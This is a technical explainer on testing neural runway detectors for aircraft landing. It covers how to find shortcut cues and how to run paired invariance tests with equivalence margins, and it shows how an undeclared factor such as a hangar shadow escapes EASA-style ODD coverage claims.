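The finding about shadows doesn't transfer directly to runways. A car casts a shadow in sunshine, so the shadow is good evidence of a car, but it is absent under cloud. A runway is flat and casts no shadow, and a hangar's shadow across it is more likely to hide it than to reveal it.

### What a heat map leaves open

A heat map shows which parts of an image the detector used, but not which property of those parts. If the map highlights the edge between asphalt and grass, the detector could be using the colour, the texture or the straightness of the line. Cappi and colleagues' scheme puts these properties in different classes.

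Masking also produces images unlike any the detector saw in training. D-RISE turns hidden areas black, so hiding the grass removes its colour and also makes the edge of the dark asphalt harder to see. Either change could explain a lower score. Other methods fill the hidden area with blur, noise or a plausible generated background. A region that matters with every kind of fill is a better candidate for a cue the detector uses than one that matters only with black, although each fill has its own side effects.

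A cue can also be too widespread for random masks to reveal. Suppose the grass border covers 20 cells of the grid and the detector needs to see only one of them. The score drops only when a mask hides all 20, which happens about once in a million masks. With 5,000 masks, the border would look irrelevant. If each mask left only a tenth of the cells visible, about 12 percent of masks would hide the whole border, but most of those would also hide the runway.

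Sensor noise is an extreme case because it affects every pixel. Covering part of a noisy image leaves the same noise everywhere else, so the attribution map can look normal. Attribution would probably not have revealed the noise sensitivity that Dario and colleagues measured. Engineers can find such cues more easily by comparing failure rates between cameras or image sources than by studying individual images.

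### Concepts and latent factors

A concept activation vector, which Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, list among the main tools for explaining whole models, can represent a property that has no location. An engineer collects images with the property, say haze, and images without it, and records the network's internal activations for both. A linear classifier trained to separate the two sets gives a direction v in the space of activations. If h is the activation for a new image and f(h) is the detection score, then

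$$\nabla_h f(h) \cdot v$$

is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves towards "more haze". A large negative value suggests that haze harms the detector.

The engineer has to think of a cue, such as haze, before testing for it, so the method is better for checking a long list of suspected cues than for finding one nobody has named. The example images can also mislead. If every sandy image comes from Doha, the "sand" direction may also encode Doha's paving and buildings.

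Latent-factor methods can start without a list of candidate cues. In a variational autoencoder, one network compresses an image into a few numbers and another rebuilds the image from them. Training penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt image, and keeps the numbers close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. In favourable cases, each number represents a separate property, such as brightness or the colour of the ground. To search for shortcuts, Müller and colleagues look for numbers that correlate with the label. They then vary these numbers one at a time so that a person can see what changes in the rebuilt image and judge whether it is a valid cue.

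This procedure finds correlations in the data, but a detector trained on the data may have ignored them. It also needs adapting for LARD, where every image contains a runway, so there is no yes-or-no label for the numbers to predict. Engineers could apply it to cropped pictures of runways and look-alikes. They could also check which numbers correlate with the detector's errors, to look for harmful factors as well as shortcuts. However, variational autoencoders tend to produce blurred images, so they may lose a 7-pixel runway or the traces of JPEG compression.

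Counterfactual methods produce an altered image instead of a saliency map. They search for the smallest change to the original that would reverse the model's decision, so comparing the two images shows what changed as well as where. If the smallest change that makes a detector miss a runway is turning the grass brown, the detector may be relying on grass colour. These methods are limited to changes the software can generate, and they may alter several properties at once.

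### Grouping the failures

Engineers can also start with the images on which the detector failed. They first have to account for declared parameters such as distance, because distant runways are harder to find and would otherwise dominate every group of failures. Bougacha and colleagues plan to score detectors separately in their three distance segments, which would allow comparisons between images with similar geometry.

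Suppose a detector misses 200 of 4,000 runways in the middle segment, or 5 percent. Software groups the missed images by visual similarity, and one group of 40 shows pale, sandy ground. Whether this matters depends on how common sand is in the whole segment. If 800 of the 4,000 images are sandy, the detector misses 5 percent of the runways in sand, the same as its overall rate. If only 160 are sandy, it misses 25 percent of the runways in sand and about 4 percent of the others, so ground type is a good candidate for a missing parameter.

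But those 160 images may show very few places. LARD 2.0 has up to 50 images of each runway in this segment, from ten poses in five sources, so four runways could supply all 160, and all four could be at one airport. The group might then reflect worn paint or an unusual hangar instead of sand. Ramos and colleagues also found that the embeddings software typically uses to compare images can contain traces of the camera and compression, so the images in a group may share only their source.

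Another option is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heat maps of many images to reveal the different ways a model reaches its answers. Its best-known finding was that an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues clustered D-RISE maps for COCO and found no such anomaly, although some clusters contained mirror images of each other.

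Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They trained image classifiers on small datasets in which a misleading cue almost always accompanied the right answer, and the validation data had the same bias. Many methods for correcting a shortcut need labels for which images contain the cue. They ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance, where very few images break the usual pattern. They know of no broadly suitable alternative apart from labelling by hand.

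This is discouraging for runways, because a shortcut is most likely where few images break the pattern, as in the earlier grass example. The results on correction were better. Methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't, and counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds counterfactual images to the training data, was the most consistent. However, Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models was unreliable with so few exceptions in the validation data. Their experiments also used classifiers and known cues, while a detector used at a real airport may rely on several unknown ones.

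### From a suspicion to a hypothesis

A bright patch or a group of failures usually has several possible explanations, and "the detector uses the background" is too vague to test. A useful hypothesis specifies one property and predicts something that the other explanations don't.

| Finding | Possible explanations | Testable hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The average heat map is bright along the runway's edge | Grass colour, grass texture, the boundary itself | The detector misses more runways when the grass turns brown and the boundary stays equally sharp |
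| Misses are concentrated at desert airports | Sand, pale concrete, worn paint | Sand increases misses even beside dark asphalt with fresh paint |
| Heat maps look normal, but most misses come from one camera | Noise, compression, the lens | Adding that camera's noise to another camera's images increases misses |
| Confidence rises with a latent number that darkens the touchdown area | Tyre marks, darker paving | Confidence falls when the tyre marks alone disappear |

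The hypothesis should also specify the detector version, the range of declared parameters and the size of the effect. For example, an engineer might predict that replacing grass with pale sand, while keeping the runway, pose and light the same, lowers the share of runways the current detector finds at 2,500 to 4,500 metres by more than two percentage points. A smaller drop would count against the prediction. If the drop occurs beside pale concrete but not beside asphalt, the missing parameter is probably the contrast between paving and ground, not the type of ground.

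The engineer should settle these details before the test and use airports that were not part of the search. Someone who checks 40 harmless properties at the usual 5 percent significance level can expect about two to look harmful by chance.

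## How is invariance to an undeclared factor tested?

Suppose engineers suspect that their detector misses a runway when a hangar's shadow falls across it. They can test this on pairs of images that differ only in the shadow. The detector is invariant to the shadow if its output stays the same, within a stated margin, when only the shadow changes. Both images in a pair show the same airport from the same distance and angle, so these factors can't explain a change in the output. Comparing average scores on separate image sets, as Lindén and colleagues did for each parameter they varied, gives less control.

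Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski (2024), in *NeRF-To-Real Tester*, used it on vision software for drones and underwater vehicles. They express the expected behaviour as

$$f(g_I(i)) = g_O(f(i))$$

where f is the software, i is an image, g_I is the change to the image and g_O is the change that should follow in the output. If engineers shift an approach image ten pixels to the right, the box should also move ten pixels to the right. If they remove a shadow, the box should stay where it is.

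The expected behaviour is an assumption about the task and can be wrong. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a 2018 method that added generated weather to driving images and assumed that the network's output should not change. The same assumption would be reasonable for a runway in light rain but not in fog that hides it completely.

A detector can also be consistent but wrong, as when it misses a runway both with and without the shadow. Runway images normally come with labels, so engineers can count how many detections the shadow removes and how many it adds.

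### The paired test in order

1. Name the factor and its range. "Shadow" is too vague, but "a building's shadow covering 10 to 40 percent of the runway" is specific enough to render and check.
2. Fix everything else, including the airport, pose, light, camera settings and detector version.
3. Make the image pairs and remove faulty ones before running the detector.
4. Choose the output to compare and the largest difference that would be acceptable.
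5. Run the detector on both images in each pair.
6. Count the pairs in which the output changed, and calculate the average difference and its uncertainty.

An invariance test needs a rule for excluding faulty image pairs. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, made pairs for image classifiers by removing one cue from each image. They excluded a pair if the removal failed, substantially changed other content or left obvious artefacts. These exclusions are also sensible for runway images. But they also kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the classifier's score by a set amount, because they wanted to trace influential cues through the network. An invariance test can't use this second rule, because it would discard the pairs in which the factor made no difference.

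Mean average precision is a poor choice of output because it is calculated over a whole image set and can't be compared between the two images in a pair. A simpler output is whether the detector found the runway, with the confidence and overlap thresholds fixed in advance. Engineers can also compare confidence scores, which may reveal an effect too small to change whether the detector finds the runway.

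Box position may need a separate check. Cappi and colleagues require the box to contain the whole runway with a margin of some pixels on each side, because the next stage receives only the crop. A box that covers 18 pixels of a runway's 20-pixel width can have an overlap of 0.9 and still cut off a corner.

Engineers should set the margin, the largest acceptable difference, before they see any results. *Accuracy of final canine retraction with and without a palatal power arm*, an orthodontic trial, based its margins on what mattered clinically and how finely the researchers could measure. For a runway detector, the margin should depend on how many extra misses the landing system can tolerate.

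### Five ways to make the pairs

Every way of making pairs can change something besides the intended factor. A control edit, which applies the same kind of processing to the image but leaves the factor unchanged, helps to measure this side effect.

| Method | What else may change | Possible control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator controls | Other objects affected by the same setting; rendering faults | Render the unchanged scene twice, or remove only the shadows away from the runway |
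| Pasted backgrounds | Seams, lighting, the runway's outline | Replace the grass with other grass of the same colour |
| Generative editing | Markings, buildings, fine texture | Have the model regenerate the scene with the factor unchanged |
| Camera-effect models | Brightness, file format, rounding of pixel values | Process and save the image with the effect set to zero |
| Repeat flights | Position, sun, weather, traffic, exposure | Compare two flights in which the factor was the same |

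Simulators offer the most control, although one setting may alter several things at once, as the shadow setting did in Fremont and colleagues' TaxiNet test. Simulators can also render conditions incorrectly. Lindén and colleagues dropped rain from their planned runway tests because X-Plane rendered the wrong textures in rainy images.

Pasting needs an accurate outline of the runway. At the far end of LARD 2.0's approach cone, where a runway is about 7 pixels wide, an error of one pixel on each side changes its width by nearly 30 percent. The lighting on the runway may also differ from that of the new background, for example if a runway photographed under cloud is pasted onto brightly lit sand. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of general object recognition, avoids choosing a new scene by placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise. This removes the information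 in the background but, like masking, produces images that no landing camera would record.

An edit can also leave part of the cue behind. *OAMixer* (2022) discusses test images in which researchers had blacked out the main object but left its shadow, so it was debatable whether a classifier should still recognise the object. A runway test could have the same problem if engineers removed a hangar but not its shadow, and then concluded that hangars don't affect the detector.

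Generative models can make convincing changes to grass or weather, but it is hard to limit what they alter. Lindén and colleagues trained one to make simulated street scenes look more like photographs. In some results, cars melted into the pavement, and buildings or whole backgrounds vanished. If a similar model turned grass into sand and also smudged the threshold stripes, the detector might fail because of the stripes.

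Camera effects are easier to add because they don't require a new scene. *SAVER* (2024) added Gaussian noise to every pixel of the images that TaxiNet received. In simulation, an aircraft that started 5 metres from the centreline had less than a 90 percent probability of getting within 1 metre of it over the next 100 metres. Repeating the run without noise would make this a paired test. Noise in a real camera varies with brightness, and the camera's processing alters it, so the result applies only to this simple noise model.

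Repeat flights provide real images but the least control. At a distance of 2 kilometres, flying the second approach 10 metres further to one side moves the runway by about 4 pixels in LARD 2.0's sample camera. Engineers can account for this shift by labelling each frame separately, but they can't undo changes in the sun or the traffic. Lindén and colleagues' ten landings at Skavsta could supply frames from similar positions. Cappi and colleagues show a real landing frame beside two synthetic copies of the view, and even these differ from it in weather.

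### How much of the drop comes from the editing?

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used a control edit to study backgrounds in general image classification. They cut out the main object in each photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In one version, the background came from another image of the same class, so a bird was pasted onto the background of a different bird photograph. In the other, the background came from an image of a randomly chosen class.

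A ResNet-50 trained on their larger dataset correctly classified 96.3 percent of the original images, 89.9 percent of those with same-class backgrounds, and 75.6 percent of those with random backgrounds. The same-class images serve as the control. Accuracy on them was 6.4 points lower than on the originals, probably in large part because of the cutting and pasting. The further drop of 14.3 points with random backgrounds is therefore a better estimate than the full 20.7 points of how much the classifier depended on the background's class.

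An equivalent test for runways would replace green grass with different green grass in one copy and with sand in another, then compare the two. The comparison would still be imperfect because a seam between grass and sand is easier to see than one between grass and grass. Engineers could make the seams more alike by replacing everything up to the horizon.

Weihl and colleagues applied the same idea to a neural radiance field, a network that learns a scene from photographs and can render it from new positions. Before moving the virtual camera, they rendered the scene from the original position and compared the result with the real photograph. Since both images have the same viewpoint, a change in the software's output between them comes from the rendering.

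### One pose in several image sources

LARD 2.0 suits a paired test of image source because Bougacha and colleagues describe each scenario in a shared file. The file gives the image size and field of view, then lists poses, each with an identifier, position, attitude, target runway, date and time. Their published example is an approach to runway 14R at Toulouse-Blagnac. The flight simulators and most of the virtual globes read the scenario file directly. Google Earth Studio needs its own format, which the generator can write at the same time.

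Bougacha and colleagues report scores for each source's test images as a whole. Because their images and trained detectors are public, other researchers could match images across sources by pose and count how often a detector finds the runway in one image but misses it in the matching image from another source.

The matched images would not have exactly the same geometry, though. The same coordinates can fall in slightly different places in different sources because satellite pictures are imperfectly aligned, elevation models differ and simulators simplify the terrain. To keep the labels accurate, Bougacha and colleagues pointed a virtual camera straight down at each threshold in each source. They trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled sets of threshold stripes and used it to find the runway corners. This gave each source its own runway coordinates, but the aircraft's position relative to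 the runway could still differ by a few metres between sources.

These offsets matter most close to the runway. A sideways offset of 3 metres changes the lateral path angle by about 0.6° at 280 metres from the threshold, but only 0.03° at 6,000 metres. If the aircraft is near the edge of the approach cone, the runway can be inside the ODD in one source and outside it in another. The same box may then count as correct in the first image and as a false detection in the second. Engineers can avoid this by leaving out pairs where the runway's status changes, or by scoring the same runway in both images regardless of status.

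Discarded images are a more serious problem. Of about 29,400 images planned for each source, quality control left 18,125 for Bing Maps and 26,959 for Flight Simulator. The two sources share between about 15,700 and 18,125 poses, depending on which are missing. Some images are missing because the pose was below ground in that source's terrain, which probably has little to do with how hard the runway is to detect. Others are missing because the markings were badly degraded, and a detector may have been most likely to fail on these.

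Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, warn that an estimate from complete pairs alone is biased if the chance that a result is missing depends on what that result would have been. Engineers should therefore report how many images they removed from each side of the pairs and why. They should remove an image for rendering faults, but not because the factor under test has made the runway hard to see.

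### A shadow test on 500 pairs

In an example with invented numbers, engineers render 500 approaches with and without a hangar's shadow on the runway. Before the test, they decide to accept a change of up to 2 percentage points in the detection rate.

| | Detected with the shadow | Missed with the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without the shadow | 470 | 18 |
| Missed without the shadow | 4 | 8 |

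The detector finds 488 of 500 runways (97.6 percent) without the shadow and 474 (94.8 percent) with it, a net loss of 14 runways, or 2.8 percentage points. The number of misses more than doubles, from 12 to 26.

The uncertainty depends mainly on the 22 pairs in which the result changed. Hengelbrock and colleagues give a variance formula for medical studies in which each patient receives two interventions, and it applies equally well to two versions of an image. If d is the net loss and p_lost and p_gained are the shares of pairs that the detector lost and gained, the standard error is

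$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_{lost} + p_{gained} - d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.036 + 0.008 - 0.028^2}{500}} \approx 0.0093$$

The 90 percent interval is the net loss plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or about 1.3 to 4.3 points. Two separate sets of 500 images with the same detection rates would give a wider interval, about 0.8 to 4.8 points, because differences between the sets would add to the uncertainty.

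To show invariance, engineers need evidence that any loss or gain is less than 2 points. They can test each limit at the 5 percent level. This is equivalent to requiring the whole 90 percent interval to lie between −2 and 2, which is why the interval is 90 percent rather than the usual 95. Here the interval extends to 4.3, so the test has not shown invariance.

The shadow result doesn't show that the loss exceeds 2 points either, because the interval starts at 1.3. *Safe and efficacious artemisinin-based combination treatments for African pregnant women with malaria*, a trial protocol, set out three possible conclusions in advance. Two treatments would be equivalent if the interval lay entirely within the margins, one would be inferior if the interval lay entirely outside them, and equivalence would not be established if the interval included a margin. The shadow result fits the third case.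 With the same proportions, engineers would need about 1,800 pairs to show that the loss was greater than 2 points.

Engineers should report losses and gains as well as the net change, because losses and gains can cancel out. If a shadow made the detector miss 400 of 5,000 runways that it would otherwise find, and find another 400 that it would otherwise miss, the net change would be zero and the interval would be about −0.9 to 0.9 percentage points. The detection rate would pass the test even though the shadow had changed the result in 16 percent of the pairs.

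### A non-significant difference

A non-significant result from an ordinary significance test does not prove invariance. For paired yes-or-no results, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which tests whether losses and gains are equally likely. In the 500-pair example, it gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the shadow probably has an effect.

Suppose the engineers had rendered only 100 pairs, and the detector had lost 4 runways and gained 1. The p-value would be about 0.38, far from significant, but the estimated loss would be 3 points, slightly worse than before, with a rough 90 percent interval from −0.6 to 6.6. The result is not significant because there is too little data. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, a detector could pass simply because its developers tested it less.

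The opposite can happen in a very large test. If the detector missed 120 of 20,000 runways only with the shadow and 80 only without it, the difference would be statistically significant, but the net loss would be only 0.2 points and its interval would lie well within the 2-point margin.

Medical researchers have often made the first mistake, claiming equivalence after a test for a difference gave a non-significant result. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. The researchers made this mistake in 59 of them.

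A strict margin requires a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that a shadow lowers the detection rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, engineers would need about 3,000 independent pairs in which the shadow never causes a missed detection. Finding 3,000 independent scenes is harder than rendering them. At Bougacha and colleagues' rendering speed, the pairs would take roughly three to eight hours, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

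### Many images of few airports

The interval for the 500 pairs is valid only if the pairs are independent. They would not be independent if the engineers had rendered 20 approaches to each of 25 airports, because every image of an airport would show the same hangar, paving and paint. A shadow that hides the threshold in one image may hide it in most of the others from that airport.

Pairing removes the effect of an airport being difficult in general, but it does not solve this problem, because the shadow may impair detection more at some airports than at others.

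A standard correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per airport and ρ is the correlation between the changes at one airport. If ρ is 0.2, then

$$\frac{500}{1 + 19 \times 0.2} \approx 104$$

so the 500 pairs carry about as much information as 104 independent ones. The 90 percent interval widens to about −0.6 to 6.2 points. The engineers can no longer be confident that the shadow has any effect, let alone that the effect is small.

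*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may be about one passage. If the results for a passage are perfectly correlated, its questions together count as one observation. The paper recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the results instead of assuming a value. For paired results, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used a version of McNemar's test for clustered data, with cases grouped by the pair of people who had read them. For runways, the natural group is the airport, since two runways at one airport often share their surroundings.

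More images of the same 25 airports would therefore help only a little. If the engineers rendered 200 approaches to each, the resulting 5,000 pairs would be equivalent to only about 122 independent pairs at the same correlation. If they instead rendered four approaches to each of 125 airports, the total would stay at 500 pairs, equivalent to about 312 independent ones.

### When a shadow matters only on pale concrete

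An average effect can hide a large effect in one part of the ODD. For example, a detector might mistake the sharp edge of a shadow on pale concrete for the side of the runway, but the same shadow may be barely visible on dark asphalt.

Suppose the engineers had planned from the start to analyse the two surfaces separately. The table splits the same 500 pairs by surface, again treating them as independent.

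| Runway surface | Pairs | Lost | Gained | Net loss (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale concrete | 100 | 14 | 1 | 13.0 | 7.0 to 19.0 |
| Dark asphalt | 400 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.8 to 1.3 |

The detector meets the 2-point margin on asphalt but fails badly on concrete. The overall loss of 2.8 points does not match the loss on either surface, and it depends on the share of concrete runways in the test. If only 5 percent had been concrete, the overall loss would have been about 0.9 points, and the detector would have passed a large enough test.

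This dependence of one factor's effect on another is called an interaction. The table alone doesn't prove that concrete is responsible, because the concrete runways may also have different surroundings or larger hangars. To separate these causes, engineers can render four versions of each scene, with and without the shadow on each surface. The interaction is the loss the shadow causes on concrete minus the loss it causes on asphalt. A real example is TaxiNet, where the aircraft's shadow caused trouble on clear afternoons but was too faint to matter under heavy cloud.

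Shadow and distance can interact in their effect on detections even if the shadow lowers the detector's confidence by the same amount at every distance. Suppose the detector reports only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, and the shadow lowers confidence by 0.1. Near the runway, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and the runway is still detected, but five kilometres away it falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and the runway is missed. Comparing confidence scores as well as detections would show whether the shadow lowers confidence more at long range or whether confidence there is already closer to the threshold.

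Engineers can't test every combination of factors this thoroughly, but software can search for harmful ones. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) presents a search for the fewest image edits that change a model's output the most. On two models that identify underwater litter, it found combinations of a few edits that caused more failures than those from a random search. A similar search could suggest that shadows and pale concrete are harmful together. Because the search targets failures, engineers would still need a fresh set of pairs to measure how often the combination causes a miss.

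### What a passed test supports

A pass supports a claim about one factor, over the range and in the contexts tested. For the asphalt runways in the example, the claim might be that hangar shadows covering 10 to 40 percent of the runway change this detector's detection rate by less than 2 percentage points in X-Plane images, at the tested distances and in clear daylight. The claim doesn't cover tree shadows, wet asphalt or a retrained version of the detector.

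The claim is also about an average over the tested images, so particular shadows may still cause failures. Xiao and colleagues found a large gap between average and worst cases in image classification. For 87.5 percent of the objects they tested, at least one background in their collection made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. If the landing system must withstand the worst shadow at each airport, engineers have to search for that shadow by varying its position and darkness. They then count an airport as a failure if any version makes the detector miss the runway.

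A pass in a simulator is stronger evidence of invariance when the simulated factor is realistic. Real shadows, for example, have softer edges when the object casting them is farther from the surface they fall on, and skylight partly fills them in. Engineers can check a few real approaches under clear and overcast skies, but these flights also differ in overall brightness, so a change in the result couldn't be attributed to shadows without further investigation.

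Pairs of runway images can't reveal whether a cue such as tyre marks causes false detections. To test that, engineers also need pairs of images without a runway, such as a straight road with and without dark skid marks.

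## What does a missing parameter do to a coverage claim?

An invariance test deals with one named factor, but regulators also want a claim that the tests reach every part of the ODD. Developers can express this as coverage, the share of required cells that contain at least one test case. They build the cells from the declared parameters, so an undeclared factor has no cells of its own and can't lower the coverage, however much it affects the detector.

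### What EASA asks for

EASA's demand for coverage appears in Issue 2 of its AI concept paper, from March 2024 (listed in EASA, 2026). The concept paper sets objectives for developers and gives "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of meeting the objectives that EASA expects to accept. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) quote DM-08 in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. It calls for the test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into blocks to see how densely the data fill them, but Stefani and colleagues point out that it doesn't say how to determine the necessary level.

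The conference paper also calls for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". Read literally, that domain includes every condition the ODD permits, even conditions that differ only in something the ODD doesn't mention. Evidence of coverage is narrower because it concerns only the parameters the ODD lists.

Neither the concept paper nor EASA's proposed rules are binding yet. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace said this proposal was due in 2026, but AVweb still described it as forthcoming. EASA (2026) took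 comments on a third issue of the concept paper until 12 August.

The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE are writing it together, as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2024, Cappi and colleagues expected it "soon". The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The target publication date is 31 December 2025 in an old copy of the working group's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*), June 2026 in slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), and December 2026 in a newer copy of EUROCAE's page. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists the standard as under development.

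### From a list to a percentage

Stefani and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose a method for turning DM-08 into a number. It has five steps:

1. Group related parameters. The type and intensity of precipitation could become a single parameter, for example, as long as the grouping doesn't hide a difference that matters for safety.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Some dependencies follow exactly from physics, and engineers have to estimate others from data.
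3. Remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Divide each parameter's range into bins, with finer bins where small changes matter more for safety.
5. Count the cells that contain at least one data point from a test.

If B is the set of cells left after the third and fourth steps, the test is complete only when

$$r_{cov} = \frac{|B_{covered}|}{|B|} = 1$$

When the ratio is below 1, the analysis lists the empty cells. Engineers turn these into new test scenarios, run them and count again.

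Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft by climbing or descending. Five variables describe each encounter.

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins in the final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height difference between the aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
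| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine values | 9 | 1 |

The first set of bins gives about 55.3 million cells, and the final set gives 192,000. Two physical constraints then reduce the number further. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come within 100 feet of the same height in the time left. At the maximum vertical speed, the largest height difference that still matters after τ seconds is

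$$h_{max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau) \text{ feet}$$

so with 10 seconds left, engineers can ignore differences above about 633 feet. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the two leave 76,416 required cells.

Earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these covered only 2,001 of the required cells, or 2.62 percent. The researchers had expected a low figure because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. Even without the constraints, the data occupied 6,455 cells, an average of about 300 rows per cell.

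Stefani and colleagues report that their reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety, but this depends on the case study's assumption that the other aircraft always flies level. If it can also descend, an aircraft below it that is descending more slowly is in danger, yet the second constraint would remove that encounter as harmless. The researchers also gave the system's previous advice a single bin, because it keeps the advice consistent and doesn't describe the aircraft's positions, but the system's next advice can still depend on it. Each final cell stands for 32 × 9 = 288 of the original ones, and a single test covers it. A parameter can therefore drop out of a coverage claim even after engineers have listed it.

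The result also depends on how strict the coverage criterion is. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, describes another EASA objective, LM-16, as anticipating coverage of pairs of parameter values. Before the constraints are applied, 6,000 well-chosen tests could include every pair of values for the three variables that still have several bins, while covering every combination takes 192,000 tests.

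One scenario is enough to fill a cell, whatever the system did in it, so a covered cell doesn't prove correct behaviour. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They compare filling a cell to running a faulty line of code, which reveals the fault only if the fault also corrupts the program's state and the corruption reaches the output. Requiring the system to pass the test in each cell would be stricter, but a system that fails 10 percent of the time in a cell would still pass a single test there nine times out of ten.

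### Five numbers and three million

VerticalCAS is an easier case than a runway detector because its five variables are also its only inputs. Cloud, worn paint or a dirty lens can't influence the advice unless they change one of those five numbers. Within a cell, the height difference can still vary by 30 feet and the time by one second, but engineers can make the cells smaller until this variation no longer matters.

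An image in LARD 2.0 has 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or about 3.1 million numbers. However narrow the pose cells become, one image in a cell can show snow and another sand. Very small cells make the parameter list for VerticalCAS sufficient in the sense of the earlier condition, but showing that a runway detector's list is sufficient would require separate evidence about everything it omits.

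Engineers couldn't always add the missing factors to the list, because the method needs parameters whose values have an order, or categories they can convert into such parameters. For example, they can replace times of day with ranges of light level. Stefani and colleagues leave purely categorical parameters for separate treatment. An engineer could replace ground type with brightness, but pale sand and pale concrete may be equally bright and still affect a detector differently.

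Full coverage of the pose cells is fairly easy to reach. About half of LARD 2.0's airports are for testing, which gives roughly 14,700 planned test poses. Dividing six parameters into five ranges each produces 15,625 cells. If random poses were equally likely to fall in each cell, the test poses would fill about 61 percent of the cells. At Bougacha and colleagues' rendering speed, producing one image for each of the remaining 6,100 cells would take about three to eight hours. Coverage would then be 100 percent, even if all the new images showed a single airport.

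### A shadow in a fully covered test set

In a hypothetical example, a building's shadow across the threshold raises a detector's failure rate from 0.1 to 10 percent of images, and the ODD doesn't mention shadows. Engineers test the detector on 10,000 images, ten in each of 1,000 pose cells, so coverage is 100 percent. The shadow appears in 100 of the images.

On average, the detector fails on about 10 of the 9,900 images without the shadow and 10 of the 100 with it. The measured failure rate is

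$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.10 \approx 0.002$$

or 0.2 percent. At an airport with a tall hangar close to the runway, the shadow appears in 40 percent of images. The failure rate there is

$$0.60 \times 0.001 + 0.40 \times 0.10 \approx 0.041$$

or 4.1 percent, about twenty times the measured rate. The detector responds to shadows exactly as it did in the test, and coverage is still 100 percent, because it depends only on the test images and the list.

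Breaking the results down by cell wouldn't reveal the problem. The 20 or so failures would be scattered over about 20 of the 1,000 cells, and a cell's distance and angle wouldn't show whether its failure involved a shadow. Someone who looked at the failed images might notice that half of them contained a shadow.

A representative test set can have the same problem. Suppose 2.5 percent of an airline's landings are at the airport with the hangar, and the shadow occurs nowhere else. It then appears in 1 percent of all the airline's approach images, just as it did in the test, so 0.2 percent is the correct average for the whole airline. But the rate is 4.1 percent at that airport and 0.1 percent at all the others.

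The missing parameter can also lead developers to choose the wrong detector. Suppose they have a second detector, B, that performs slightly worse without the shadow but is much less sensitive to it.

| Detector | Failure rate without the shadow | Failure rate with the shadow | Test set (1% with shadow) | Airport with the hangar (40% with shadow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 10% | 0.20% | 4.06% |
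| B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.30% | 0.38% |

Developers who go by the test score will choose A, although it fails more than ten times as often as B at the airport with the hangar.

If engineers add the shadow to the parameter list with two values, present and absent, the number of required cells doubles to 2,000. Suppose the 100 images with the shadow are in 100 different pose cells. They fill 100 of the required cells and the images without the shadow fill 1,000, so coverage drops from 100 to 55 percent even though the images and the detector have not changed.

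Stefani and colleagues' companion paper adds a check on representativeness, which comes before the count of cells. For each parameter, engineers set a target distribution P, from real flight data if they have them and otherwise from simulation, physical reasoning or expert judgement. They then compare it with the distribution Q in the dataset, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$D_{KL} = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

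which is zero when the two match. The researchers suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, though they stress that these are not regulatory limits.

If the shadow were a declared parameter with a target of 40 percent, a test set with 1 percent would have a divergence of about 1.2 and clearly fail. Because the shadow is undeclared, it has no target to compare the test set against. Even if it were declared, a target for the whole airline would be 1 percent, which the test set would match exactly. The check would reveal the problem only if engineers had both declared the shadow and set targets for individual airports.

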